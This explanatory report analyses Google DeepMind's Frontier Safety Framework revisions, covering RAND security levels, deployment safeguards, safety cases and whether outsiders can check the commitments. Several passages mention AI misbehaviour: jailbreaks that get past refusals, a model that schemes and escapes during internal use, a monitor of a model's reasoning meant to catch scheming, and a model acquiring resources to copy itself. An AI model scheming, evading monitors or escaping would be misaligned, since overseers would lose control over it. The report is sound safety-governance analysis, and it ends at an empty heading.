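# Google DeepMind's change from listed safeguard levels to case-by-case safeguard decisions

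## What the framework is for and what the dispute is about

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind the Gemini models, has published for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable systems. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or speeding up AI research beyond society's ability to manage it. The first version, published in May 2024, listed numbered levels of safeguards. Since February 2025, the company has decided on safeguards for released models case by case, through an internal review. People disagree about what was lost in that change, and much of the disagreement is about how far an outsider can tell from the rules what Google has committed to do.

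### Why a company publishes such rules

Other companies published frontier AI safety policies before Google did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that companies began publishing such policies that September. Sixteen companies agreed to adopt them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

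In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that Google wanted the framework to put tests and safeguards in place for risks that existing models did not yet pose. Google also hoped that publishing its approach would help the industry agree on common standards. The announcement acknowledged that stronger safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access to useful abilities.

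Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and are now partly a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk. The wording of a framework therefore matters more than it did, because a duty to comply with one's own rules is weaker when the rules are vague.

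### From a dangerous ability to a release

The framework links four things: a dangerous ability, a test that gives warning of it, a safeguard, and a decision about release.

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum ability it would need to do so. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), has five CCLs. A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The other four cover cyberattack, harmful manipulation and two degrees of automation in AI research. Version 3.1 also has a lower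 threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe.

The warning comes from "early warning evaluations", which test how close a model has come to a CCL. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold somewhat before the CCL, because a model may improve considerably between rounds of testing. For example, a model that can answer most questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, but cannot guide a novice through the whole job, might cross the alert threshold for biological weapons without reaching the CCL. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aimed to test again at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted models to reach the alert threshold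 before they came within one of these intervals of a CCL.

After an alarm, the company must draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but under version 3.1 it may also include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

Security mitigations are safeguards that protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that hold its abilities. One example is a software interface that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. The case for guarding weights is largely that a thief who takes them gets a trained model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for a finished model to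 process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Version 3.1 extends this protection to cover tampering with the weights as well as theft.

Deployment mitigations apply to a model in use. Google can train the model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, monitor what users ask, verify who they are and close their accounts. These measures don't stop someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines, where they can train away the refusals and Google can't monitor them. So a company that is confident in its deployment mitigations still has to worry about security.

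Some risk remains whatever the safeguards, and the framework calls this residual risk. For example, a patient attacker might find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals) and collect useful answers before Google notices. For a model that has reached a CCL, the company must make a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that others can assess. It must argue that such risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. In a safety case for biological weapons, Google might argue that hired testers could not reliably break the refusals, only vetted laboratories will have access, and attempts to misuse similar models have been rare, so the release adds little to the likelihood of an attack. Version 3.1 allows for all these kinds of consideration. An internal body, identified only as the "appropriate governance function", then decides whether the residual risk is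 acceptable. Google may release the model to outside users only after that decision.

Version 3.1 leaves room for a restricted release, since a small private release may count as much less risky than a public one. Google chose this kind of release for Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. On 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and restrict who could use it.

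### RAND's five security levels

Later versions of Google's framework rely on RAND's scale of security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each level corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker to resist | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
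| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

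RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for a system at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google has since added its own level, called 2+, between SL2 and SL3.

Each of RAND's levels has a goal, the attacker to stop, and a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that should be roughly enough to stop them. RAND said the benchmarks were guidance for security teams, not a compliance standard. Google's current text adopts the goals but not the benchmarks, so people can agree that a model needs SL3 and still disagree about whether a company has reached it. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some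 thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

The scale is still in use. In 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same five classes of attacker to the theft of research ideas, which are harder to protect than model weights because a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

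### The four versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework on its safety page.

| Version | Date | How Google sets safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | From two lists: security levels 0 to 4 and deployment levels 0 to 3 |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended RAND level for security; a safety case and internal review for deployment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | As in 2.0, with broad criteria for when the remaining risk is acceptable |
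| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A residual risk assessment at every TCL and CCL, with a safety case added at a CCL |

Version 3.1 still appears to be the newest in early December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found it at the top of Google's list in late September. The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed CCLs and TCLs separately, the latter introduced in version 3.1.

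The table shows that security safeguards kept a numbered scale throughout, though Google replaced its own scale with RAND's. Version 2.0 replaced the scale for deployment safeguards with a procedure. Anyone arguing about the loss of listed levels therefore has to specify which kind of safeguard they mean.

### What makes a commitment checkable

A checkable commitment is a promise whose keeping or breaking an outsider could establish from evidence available to them. It needs five parts:

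- a trigger, the event that brings the promise into force, such as a stated score on a named test;
- a required measure, what the company must then do, such as verify the identity of every user who asks about dangerous pathogens;
- evidence, something outsiders can see that bears on whether the company did it, such as an independent tester's published results;
- a decision-maker, an identifiable person or body who rules on whether the measure is good enough;
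- a consequence, what follows if the measure is missing, such as keeping the model off the market.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, but decides in private what counts as dangerous and what counts as ready. It can then release whatever it likes, and no outsider could show that it broke its promise. The company may still be sincere, and its safeguards may be excellent. A company can protect a model well without promising anything that outsiders can check.

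Each part of a rule can also be stronger or weaker. A rule can have a precise trigger but a vague measure, or a detailed measure that nobody outside the company can observe. A revision may therefore strengthen a commitment in one respect while weakening it in another.

METR's survey covers many of the same topics. METR looked for nine common elements in the companies' policies, including capability thresholds, safeguards, accountability and conditions for halting deployment or development, and found all nine in version 3.0 of Google's framework. This shows that the framework has wording on each element, but not whether anyone outside Google could establish that the company had acted on that wording.

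### Three views of the change

If security rules are too flexible, according to RAND, an organisation can follow them faithfully and remain insecure, but if they are too prescriptive, it starts to focus on the listed items instead of its real needs. General security frameworks have become more flexible in recent years, which RAND thinks is reasonable where a company mostly risks its own money. RAND is more worried about cases where a failure would hurt the public, because organisations left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what good security requires.

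The dispute over Google's framework is a version of that problem, and people take three views of it.

One view is that Google made the framework less specific by replacing the levels and measures in the 2024 text, which an outsider could point to, with the judgement of an internal body. Another is that the safeguards improved, because a review of the particular model and threat can require more than a fixed list would. A third is that little was lost, because the 2024 levels were too loose and tentative to bind anyone.

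Google DeepMind views its own revisions favourably. Google DeepMind (2025) called the new deployment procedure "more rigorous" when it introduced version 2.0, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as the company's "most comprehensive approach yet". Because the company is describing its own work, these claims carry little weight until someone compares them with what the reviews have produced. A published review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges that version 3.1 improves the framework but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

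People who say Google gave up specificity and people who say its safeguards improved could both be right, because the first claim is about what outsiders can verify and the second is about how well Google protects its models. The main disagreement is over whether Google had ever offered anything specific enough to lose, which depends on what the 2024 levels required.

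## What the 2024 security and deployment levels said

Version 1.0 was seven pages long, and its levels filled less than two of those pages. Google DeepMind set out the levels in two tables, one for security and one for deployment. Each row briefly described a protection and listed some measures for achieving it. Both scales rose from a "status quo" level, so that Google could match the strength of the protection to the danger of the model.

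### Five levels of security

The security levels mostly limit which people inside Google can access a model's raw weights without anyone else's approval, with fewer people allowed at higher levels.

| Security level | Approximate RAND level | Who could still open the raw weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | None given | Anyone whom ordinary access controls admit |
| 1: Controlled access | L3 | A limited group, for the most valuable models |
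| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | L3 to L4 | The core research team, plus exceptions for business need |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | L4 | Developers who have that access, but only from hardened workstations |
| 4: Advanced protection | L5 | Generally nobody |

Level 0 consisted of the controls any competent software company would have. Google's examples were multi-factor authentication, basic access controls, secure software development standards and red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers.

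At level 1, Google would maintain its access control lists (the records of which accounts may open which files) and keep an unforgeable record of each model's origins. The measures include locking down the storage of models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) and separating models in development from those in production. For the record of origins, Google named build level 3 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a published industry standard. No other measure in either table refers to a specific outside standard.

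At level 2, Google would change its machine learning tools so that people outside the core research team could no longer open raw weights on their own authority. At level 3, the people who kept that access would have to work through tamper-resistant computers that log their actions in more detail, because one of them might copy the weights out or an attacker might take over one of their accounts.

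Level 4 removes access to model weights for nearly everyone, including groups acting together. Google would build its own AI chips to support confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. It would dedicate hardware to training and running valuable models, and minimise the "trusted computing base", the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

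The RAND figure at level 1 in Google DeepMind (2024) is L3. In the PDF it looks like "L3.5" because the footnote mark 5 follows the full stop, and the plain-text copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, runs the two together. RAND's scale has no half levels. The footnote refers to RAND's 2023 interim report. RAND published its final report, with the levels SL1 to SL5, thirteen days after version 1.0, so a reader can't treat Google's "L" numbers as exact SL numbers.

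The measures don't match closely either. RAND's final benchmark for SL3 includes a programme against insider threats, red-teaming by an elite outside team, approval by several people for sensitive interactions with the weights, and two independent layers of security. Google's row for level 1 lists none of these. For SL5, RAND calls for eight independent layers and, except for models in production use, storage on a completely isolated network. Google's row for level 4 lists neither. RAND already expects the main technique in that row, confidential computing, at SL4 where the technology is available.

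DeepMind staff explained part of this gap in the discussion of a critical review by Stein-Perlman (2024), *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. They said they had left out many of RAND's example measures, including the insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, because Google already took them. The rows were therefore additions to a baseline that Google had not described, and an outsider could not work out from the table everything that a given level involved.

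The reply also affects how to read the label "status quo". Stein-Perlman took it to mean that Google was at level 0 out of 4, which he found disappointing for a company with a reputation for excellent security. If Google was already doing some of what RAND expects at its third level, its actual security was better than the row for level 0 suggests.

Stein-Perlman also objected that some people could still access the model weights alone at every security level below the top one. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said it was introducing a rule against anyone having such access, though it had not announced that the rule was in place. DeepMind staff replied that a company using a cloud provider has to trust that provider not to look at its models, and they doubted that Anthropic had meant to claim protection against that.

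### Four levels of deployment safeguards

The deployment table covered models and their "descendants", such as versions that Google has trained further. Google DeepMind called the table's options "illustrative" and said it would have to tailor them. It explained that a dangerous ability may be closely tied to a useful one, that misuse can be hard to tell from beneficial use, and that the risk depends on where and how people use the model. For example, a model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed can help both a vaccine researcher and someone growing a pathogen, and the two may ask it the same question. Google DeepMind did not call the security measures illustrative, though it introduced both tables as levels that "may be applied".

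Level 0 consisted of safety training and filters against misuse in general. Level 1 safeguards targeted the particular dangerous ability. Google would apply, "where appropriate", the full range of safeguards then usual in the industry, including refusal training, filters that detect misuse, and procedures for responding to it. Level 1's requirements would therefore depend on what other companies were doing. Google would also have red teams test the safeguards periodically, but it did not specify a result the safeguards had to achieve or make release conditional on the test results.

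At level 3, Google would need high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous ability. It would also restrict and monitor its own staff's use of the model and keep security high. In May 2024, Google described the technical means of reaching this level as an open research problem, so it had no known way to provide level 3 if a model needed it.

### The target at deployment level 2

Level 2, "Safety case with red team validation", was therefore the highest level for which Google could describe a method. It also outlasted the other levels, because Google DeepMind derived the release process in version 2.0 from it.

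Under this method, Google first makes a safety case that considers factors such as the dangerous ability and the setting in which people will use the model. It uses the safety case to derive a robustness target, which states how well the safeguards must withstand attack. Google then applies safeguards much like those at level 1, and a red team attacks them before release. Google deploys the model only after demonstrating that the safeguards meet the target. Version 1.0 did not define "safety case". It used the safety case to help set the target, whereas later versions use the term for the argument that the safeguards are good enough.

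The purpose of all this was to keep the number of incidents below "a prespecified amount". Incidents happen after release, while a red team measures robustness before release, so Google would need some way to get from one to the other. A simple version, with invented numbers, shows what that takes. Suppose Google will accept an average of one serious incident a year and expects 200 serious attempts at misuse. The expected number of incidents is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed:

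200 × 0.005 = 1

The safeguards must therefore stop 99.5% of attempts. If a red team made 600 independent, realistic attempts and all of them failed, Google could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.5%. But if attackers made 2,000 attempts a year, safeguards that only just met the target would allow ten incidents. RAND likewise notes that when many operations to steal weights are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation.

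In version 1.0, Google did not define an incident, give the tolerable number of incidents or the period it covered, or say how it would estimate the number of attempts. It also did not say how skilled the red team should be, whether its members would come from outside the company, who would set the target, or whether anyone outside the company would see the target.

Even so, level 2 was meaningfully stricter than level 1. Under level 2, Google would set a target before seeing the test results, so a model could fail, and a model that failed would not be released. At level 1, even if a red team found serious weaknesses, Google would still have to decide afterwards how much they mattered.

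Deployment Level 2 also included some protection against improper use inside Google, "such as" automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. The list ends with "Security Level 2" (the lockdown of unilateral access), which could be either a requirement or another example. This is the only place where Google connected the deployment and security tables by number.

Stein-Perlman complained that Google had not said whether "deployment" covered a model that only its own staff used. DeepMind staff replied that it meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and that level 2 dealt with internal use separately. Stein-Perlman answered that the level 2 passage seemed to be about employees misusing a model, and that the greater worry was a model that schemes and escapes while the company is using it to develop AI. The staff agreed that the deployment safeguards addressed only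 misuse. They had started with misuse because they thought it was likely to appear first, and Google had listed misaligned AI as future work.

### No safeguard level for any CCL

Version 1.0 had seven critical capability levels (CCLs) in four areas. In biosecurity, one covered a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another covered a model that helps an expert develop a new one. In cybersecurity, one covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another covered a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks. The autonomy level covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. In AI research, one level covered a significant acceleration, such as a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress, and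 the other covered full automation at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Google DeepMind explained its reasons for each CCL but did not assign any of them a safeguard level. For example, it said why a model that automates AI research would be dangerous, but not whether it would protect such a model at security level 1 or 4. This was easy to miss because most of the CCLs had "level 1" in their names. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, that label was unrelated to level 1 in the tables of safeguards.

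Google acknowledged the gap and said, under future work, that it would develop plans that map the CCLs to the two sets of levels as it came to understand the risks better. In the launch announcement, Dragan and colleagues also described matching specific safeguards to CCLs as continuing work. The mapping was still unfinished later that year, when members of the team behind the framework summarized their research in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called the mapping a key area of focus while they piloted the framework, and accepted critics' observation that version 1.0 contained no commitments.

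Without a mapping, Google would choose the level after the alarm, in a response plan based on the CCL, the test results, any further risks found in the review, and the deployment context. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should weigh overall benefits against risks. Choosing the level only after the alarm fits poorly with Google's statement in version 1.0 that responsible scaling includes preparing plans for safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level.

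In August 2024, METR compared Google's framework with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already linked dangers to safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe would trigger a fixed set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These included security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Each way of offering the model to customers also had to pass intensive red-teaming by experts. OpenAI scored models for risk after safeguards and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or lower. Some of the engineering measures in Google's framework, such as tamper-resistant workstations, were more specific than any in the other two companies' text on security. However, Google said less about when it would have to adopt its measures.

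G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, later published a framework with numbered levels for both security and deployment. The framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assigned every capability threshold a required security level and a required deployment level, which G42 had to reach before a model reached the threshold. G42 had to restrict deployment if it could not reach the deployment level, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it could not reach the security level.

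Google also had little time to add such a mapping to its tables. It described version 1.0 as a pilot, aimed to put it into practice by early 2025, and replaced it with version 2.0 in February 2025.

### What would happen if safeguards were not ready

Google DeepMind recognised that a model might reach the threshold on an early warning test before safeguards at the right level were ready. In that case, it said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols. Its only example was a more precise early warning test for the CCL in question. Either course was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google DeepMind did not deploy a model with a CCL's abilities without appropriate deployment safeguards.

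The deadlines differ because the dangers begin at different times. Thieves can steal a model's weights during training, so security has to be in place before the model reaches the CCL. Outside users can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so the deployment safeguards aren't needed until release.

The alarm's safety margin allows an alternative to a hold. The margin is a sixfold increase in effective compute, which Google roughly equated with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Suppose a model passes the alarm for helping amateurs with biological threats halfway through training, and Google decides that the model needs security level 2 when only level 1 is in place. Google could stop training until its engineers had changed the tools, or it could continue, test the model at every doubling of effective compute, and stop only if the new tests showed that the CCL was close.

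Similarly, Google could release a model without the extra safeguards if more precise tests showed that it had not yet reached the CCL, because the ban on deployment applied only to models with a CCL's abilities. Google defined those abilities fairly strictly, including whatever a model could do after reasonably foreseeable further training or with additional software built around it.

A model could therefore trigger the alert without Google having to stop anything. Google's firm commitment in the clause covered models that reached a CCL, but it depended on the meaning of "appropriate", which Google had not yet tied to any level in its tables.

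Anthropic and OpenAI used stronger language at the time, according to passages METR collected. Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, delaying their deployment, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out the top category, "critical". OpenAI also left room for judgement, since it could continue work on capabilities if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

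## What replaced the levels between 2025 and 2026

Google replaced both its deployment levels and its security levels in version 2.0, in February 2025. It turned one of the four deployment levels into a procedure and applied that procedure to every dangerous ability on its misuse list. For security, it still used numbered levels, but it took them from RAND and for the first time recommended one for each ability. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it loosened some of these rules, tightened others and extended them to more kinds of release.

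### The release process in version 2.0

Version 2.0 has a three-step process for any model that reaches a misuse critical capability level (CCL). In the first step, Google develops safeguards and a safety case together. The safeguards target the dangerous capability and include, as appropriate, safety training, filters that detect misuse, and procedures for responding to it. Google tests how well the safeguards work, studies how attackers would try to get around them, and writes a safety case covering factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse.

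An internal governance body then reviews the safety case. Google DeepMind said it would make the model generally available only after that body found the case adequate for each CCL the model had reached. A model that could help with both biological weapons and cyberattacks would therefore need an adequate case on both. After release, Google updates the safety case through more red-teaming and new threat research, and may also change the safeguards.

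Google DeepMind said in a footnote that it had derived this process from deployment level 2 in version 1.0. It explained that the process extends naturally to dangers that would once have called for level 3, under which nobody could access the capability, and that it is worth applying to every CCL. Google DeepMind also made this last point in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

In 2024 Google had no known way to provide level 3 safeguards. Under the 2025 process it doesn't need a separate level, because if an ability is too dangerous for any user to have, Google has to show in its safety case that no user can get it. If Google can't show that, the model should stay unreleased.

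For some abilities, the new process was also stricter than version 1.0. In 2024, Google could have assigned a CCL deployment level 1, which did not make release depend on a test result. Under version 2.0, every misuse CCL triggers a review that the model must pass before general release.

### What Google left out of deployment level 2

Google kept the safety case, the targeted safeguards and the rule that it must provide evidence before release. It dropped the figure the safeguards had to meet.

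In 2024 Google DeepMind intended to set a limit on incidents and a robustness target before the red team began testing. In version 2.0, reviewers decide whether the safety case is adequate, and the process does not require anyone to define "adequate" before the test results arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team gets past the safeguards in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%. If Google had set a target of 0.5% beforehand, the model would fail, and Google would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. Under version 2.0, the reviewers could decide that 2% is adequate because they expect few people to try, and they might be right. They could still choose to set a target beforehand, but Google no longer promised that they would.

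Red-teaming also became less prominent. Deployment level 2 required a red team to validate the safeguards before release. In the misuse process of version 2.0, Google mentioned red-teaming only as a step after release. It said it would run "assurance evaluations" before release but did not define the term, and these may well have included red-teaming. In version 3.0, Google named red-teaming again, as an example of testing before release.

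The misuse part of version 2.0 also has no equivalent of the monitoring and logging that deployment level 2 had suggested as protection against misuse by Google's own staff. A new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control, includes an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. But the monitor is meant to detect a scheming model, not an employee who asks an unreleased model for help with a pathogen.

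Google DeepMind addressed insider misuse more than a year later, in version 3.1. It said that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions were effective against insider misuse at the current misuse thresholds, and that it needed no additional measures. It gave no evidence for this position.

Version 2.0 was also narrower because Google tied the review to "general availability", which it defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. A preview for selected customers could therefore go ahead without a review. In version 1.0, Google had used only the word "deployment", which DeepMind staff explained as external deployment. Google closed this gap in version 3.0, seven months after version 2.0.

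### A RAND level for each dangerous ability

Google matched security levels to abilities in version 2.0, after putting this off in version 1.0. The recommendations have changed once since then.

| Dangerous ability | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Help with cyberattacks | SL2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
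| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for biological and similar weapons because the people whom such a model would help most have few resources, and so are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. For cyberattacks, it thought a stolen model could do damage at scale, but that defenders' security might improve at the same time. The net harm from a theft was therefore unclear, which Google saw as a reason against security that would slow innovation. It recommended higher levels for AI research because a thief could use the stolen model to build more powerful ones. For models that could fully automate AI research, Google wanted exceptional security even if it substantially slowed innovation, but stressed that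 the whole field had to adopt it.

One weakness in the argument about weapons is that the person who steals a model need not be the person who misuses it. A criminal group or an angry employee could take the weights and post them online, and anyone with modest resources could then download them. Google acknowledged in the same table that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

These levels were also recommendations. Google described each one as the minimum the field should apply and said its own security might often be better. It could adjust a level if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if Google judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks.

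Google adopted RAND's goals without RAND's measures, and this matters more for outsiders than the choice of level. RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes storing weights only on servers, keeping encryption keys in a managed system, logging all sensitive interactions and submitting to mandatory external reviews. An outsider could ask Google about each of these measures. The goal of SL2 is that a system can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and an outsider would need to know a lot about Google's systems and the attackers to test whether Google meets it.

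Google expected the concrete measures to change substantially as research advanced. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind put short lists of example measures in footnotes. Level 2 "may include" access management, physical security and secure storage. Level 3 may add measures that prevent any one person from opening the weights alone, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. These are mostly categories of protection, while the 2024 table was more concrete and included tamper-resistant workstations and a named standard for recording a model's origins.

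### Whether SL2 was a step down

In the 2024 table, the first level above the status quo was roughly RAND L3. In 2025 Google recommended SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks. Together, the two documents seem to show that Google lowered its requirements by a level.

Google had not required L3 for anything. Stein-Perlman complained in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* that the 2024 safeguards were not tied to test results or other triggers. Google could have kept a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons at the status quo level without contradicting its own table. Before it recommended SL2, Google had not recommended any level.

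The numbers are also on different scales. The 2024 table gave no RAND figure for Google's status quo, so readers can't tell from it whether SL2 is above or below that level.

The recommended level, SL2, may be below Google's existing security, because DeepMind staff said in 2024 that Google already took some of the measures in RAND's benchmark for SL3. If so, Google probably needed to add little to meet the recommendation, though competitors with weaker security may have needed to add more.

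The lockdown of unilateral access seems to have moved to a higher level. The 2024 table placed it at security level 2, and deployment level 2 mentioned that security level as either a requirement or an example. In version 3.0, Google listed preventing unilateral access among its examples for level 3, which it recommended only for models that substantially accelerate AI research. So for a model that helps with biological weapons, the 2024 text loosely suggested locking down unilateral access, and the later versions do not.

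### Version 3.0 and acceptable risk

Version 3.0, of September 2025, sets out when Google DeepMind considers a risk acceptable. A model below every CCL passes automatically. For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, the risk is acceptable "if, for example", two conditions are met. The deployment safeguards must have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. The security of the weights must also have reached the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

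That last phrase makes the recommended level optional. Google gave two examples of how lower security could be adequate. It might match the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or the benefits of publishing the weights might outweigh the risks. For example, Google recommends level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research. If Google has reached only level 2, but a competitor protects a similar model at level 2, Google can judge its own security adequate and proceed. Version 2.0 already allowed Google to adjust a recommendation on similar grounds, but under version 3.0 it can leave the recommendation unchanged and accept a model secured below that level.

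The words "for example" loosened the section further, since they implied that Google might accept a risk on grounds it had not listed. Google also said that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It conceded that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. The same is probably true of any company's assessments, but it means that two careful reviewers could disagree about the same evidence without either breaking a rule.

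Google became more specific about deployment safeguards. It listed more possible measures, including account moderation, user verification, finding and patching jailbreaks, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). It also added a standard for reviewing the safeguards, where version 2.0 had none. Reviewers are to find the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

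Google also named five factors that a safety case for misuse "could" take into account:

- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk, judged for example by how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks;
- the likelihood and consequences of misuse, of later gains in the model's capabilities, and of someone getting round the safeguards or disabling them;
- the scale of the release, and whether it is public or private;
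- the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models;
- how often people have tried to misuse models at the same CCL, and how serious the results were.

The list gives a much better idea of what Google's reviewers discuss. However, Google made none of the factors compulsory, gave them no weights and set no figure for an acceptable increase in risk. It also slightly changed its definition of a safety case, which in version 2.0 had to show how Google had "minimised" severe risks to an appropriate level, and in version 3.0 only how it had "reduced" them.

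Version 3.0 also removed the numbers from some of the triggers. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had illustrated the CCL for accelerating AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and a model reached one of the cyber CCLs if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Under version 3.0, AI progress has to accelerate substantially "from historical rates", and a cyber model has to provide "sufficient" help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that most need rigorous treatment. The new wording may track severe harm more closely than a cost ratio did, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model has reached a CCL, which is when safeguards become due.

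Google's post-release rules became looser in one respect and stricter in another. In version 2.0, Google said it "will" update the safety case through red-teaming and new threat research. In version 3.0, it said it "may" do so if monitoring shows a need, but added that any material update would go back to the governance function for review.

### More kinds of release

Version 2.0 applied the review to general availability. In version 3.0, Google extended it to all external deployments, including previews and releases to selected customers. For models that reach a CCL in AI research, Google also extended it to large-scale internal deployments. Flynn and colleagues explained that such deployments can themselves pose a risk.

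This makes sense especially for AI research. A model that speeds up Google's own researchers has most of its effect inside the company and could do harm there before any customer uses it. The safeguards Google listed for these models reflect this: limits on what a model can access or do, monitoring, audits, and training meant to align the model with its developers' intentions. For the misuse CCLs, Google still required a review only for external releases.

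### The comparison with other developers' models

Google has said since version 2.0 that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry applies them. In that version it also said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Read literally, that sentence allowed Google to abandon any part of the framework if competitors did less. Google removed it in version 3.0 but made other developers a consideration in individual decisions, through the fourth factor in a safety case and the alternative test for security.

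Google bases this reasoning on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It argues that its own release is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has reached the same CCL and has weaker safeguards, because attackers already have an easier option.

Whether this is right depends on who gets past which safeguards. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek help with a pathogen. A competitor's model fails to stop 10% of them, while Google's would fail to stop 2%. If the 20 people who can get past Google's safeguards are simply the most skilled, they are among the 100 who already succeed with the competitor's model, and Google's release adds nobody. If success is mostly luck and everyone tries both models, Google's release gives the 900 who failed another chance:

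900 × 0.02 = 18

That is nearly as many as the 20 people Google's model would have helped if it had been the only model available. The comparison therefore supports a release only if Google has evidence that the same people would succeed with either model. Google did not ask for that evidence in the framework.

Google lists this factor only for misuse, not for AI research, presumably because another company's public model does little to offset the risks of running a powerful model inside Google. The security test, however, allows the comparison for both kinds of CCL.

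### Lower thresholds in version 3.1

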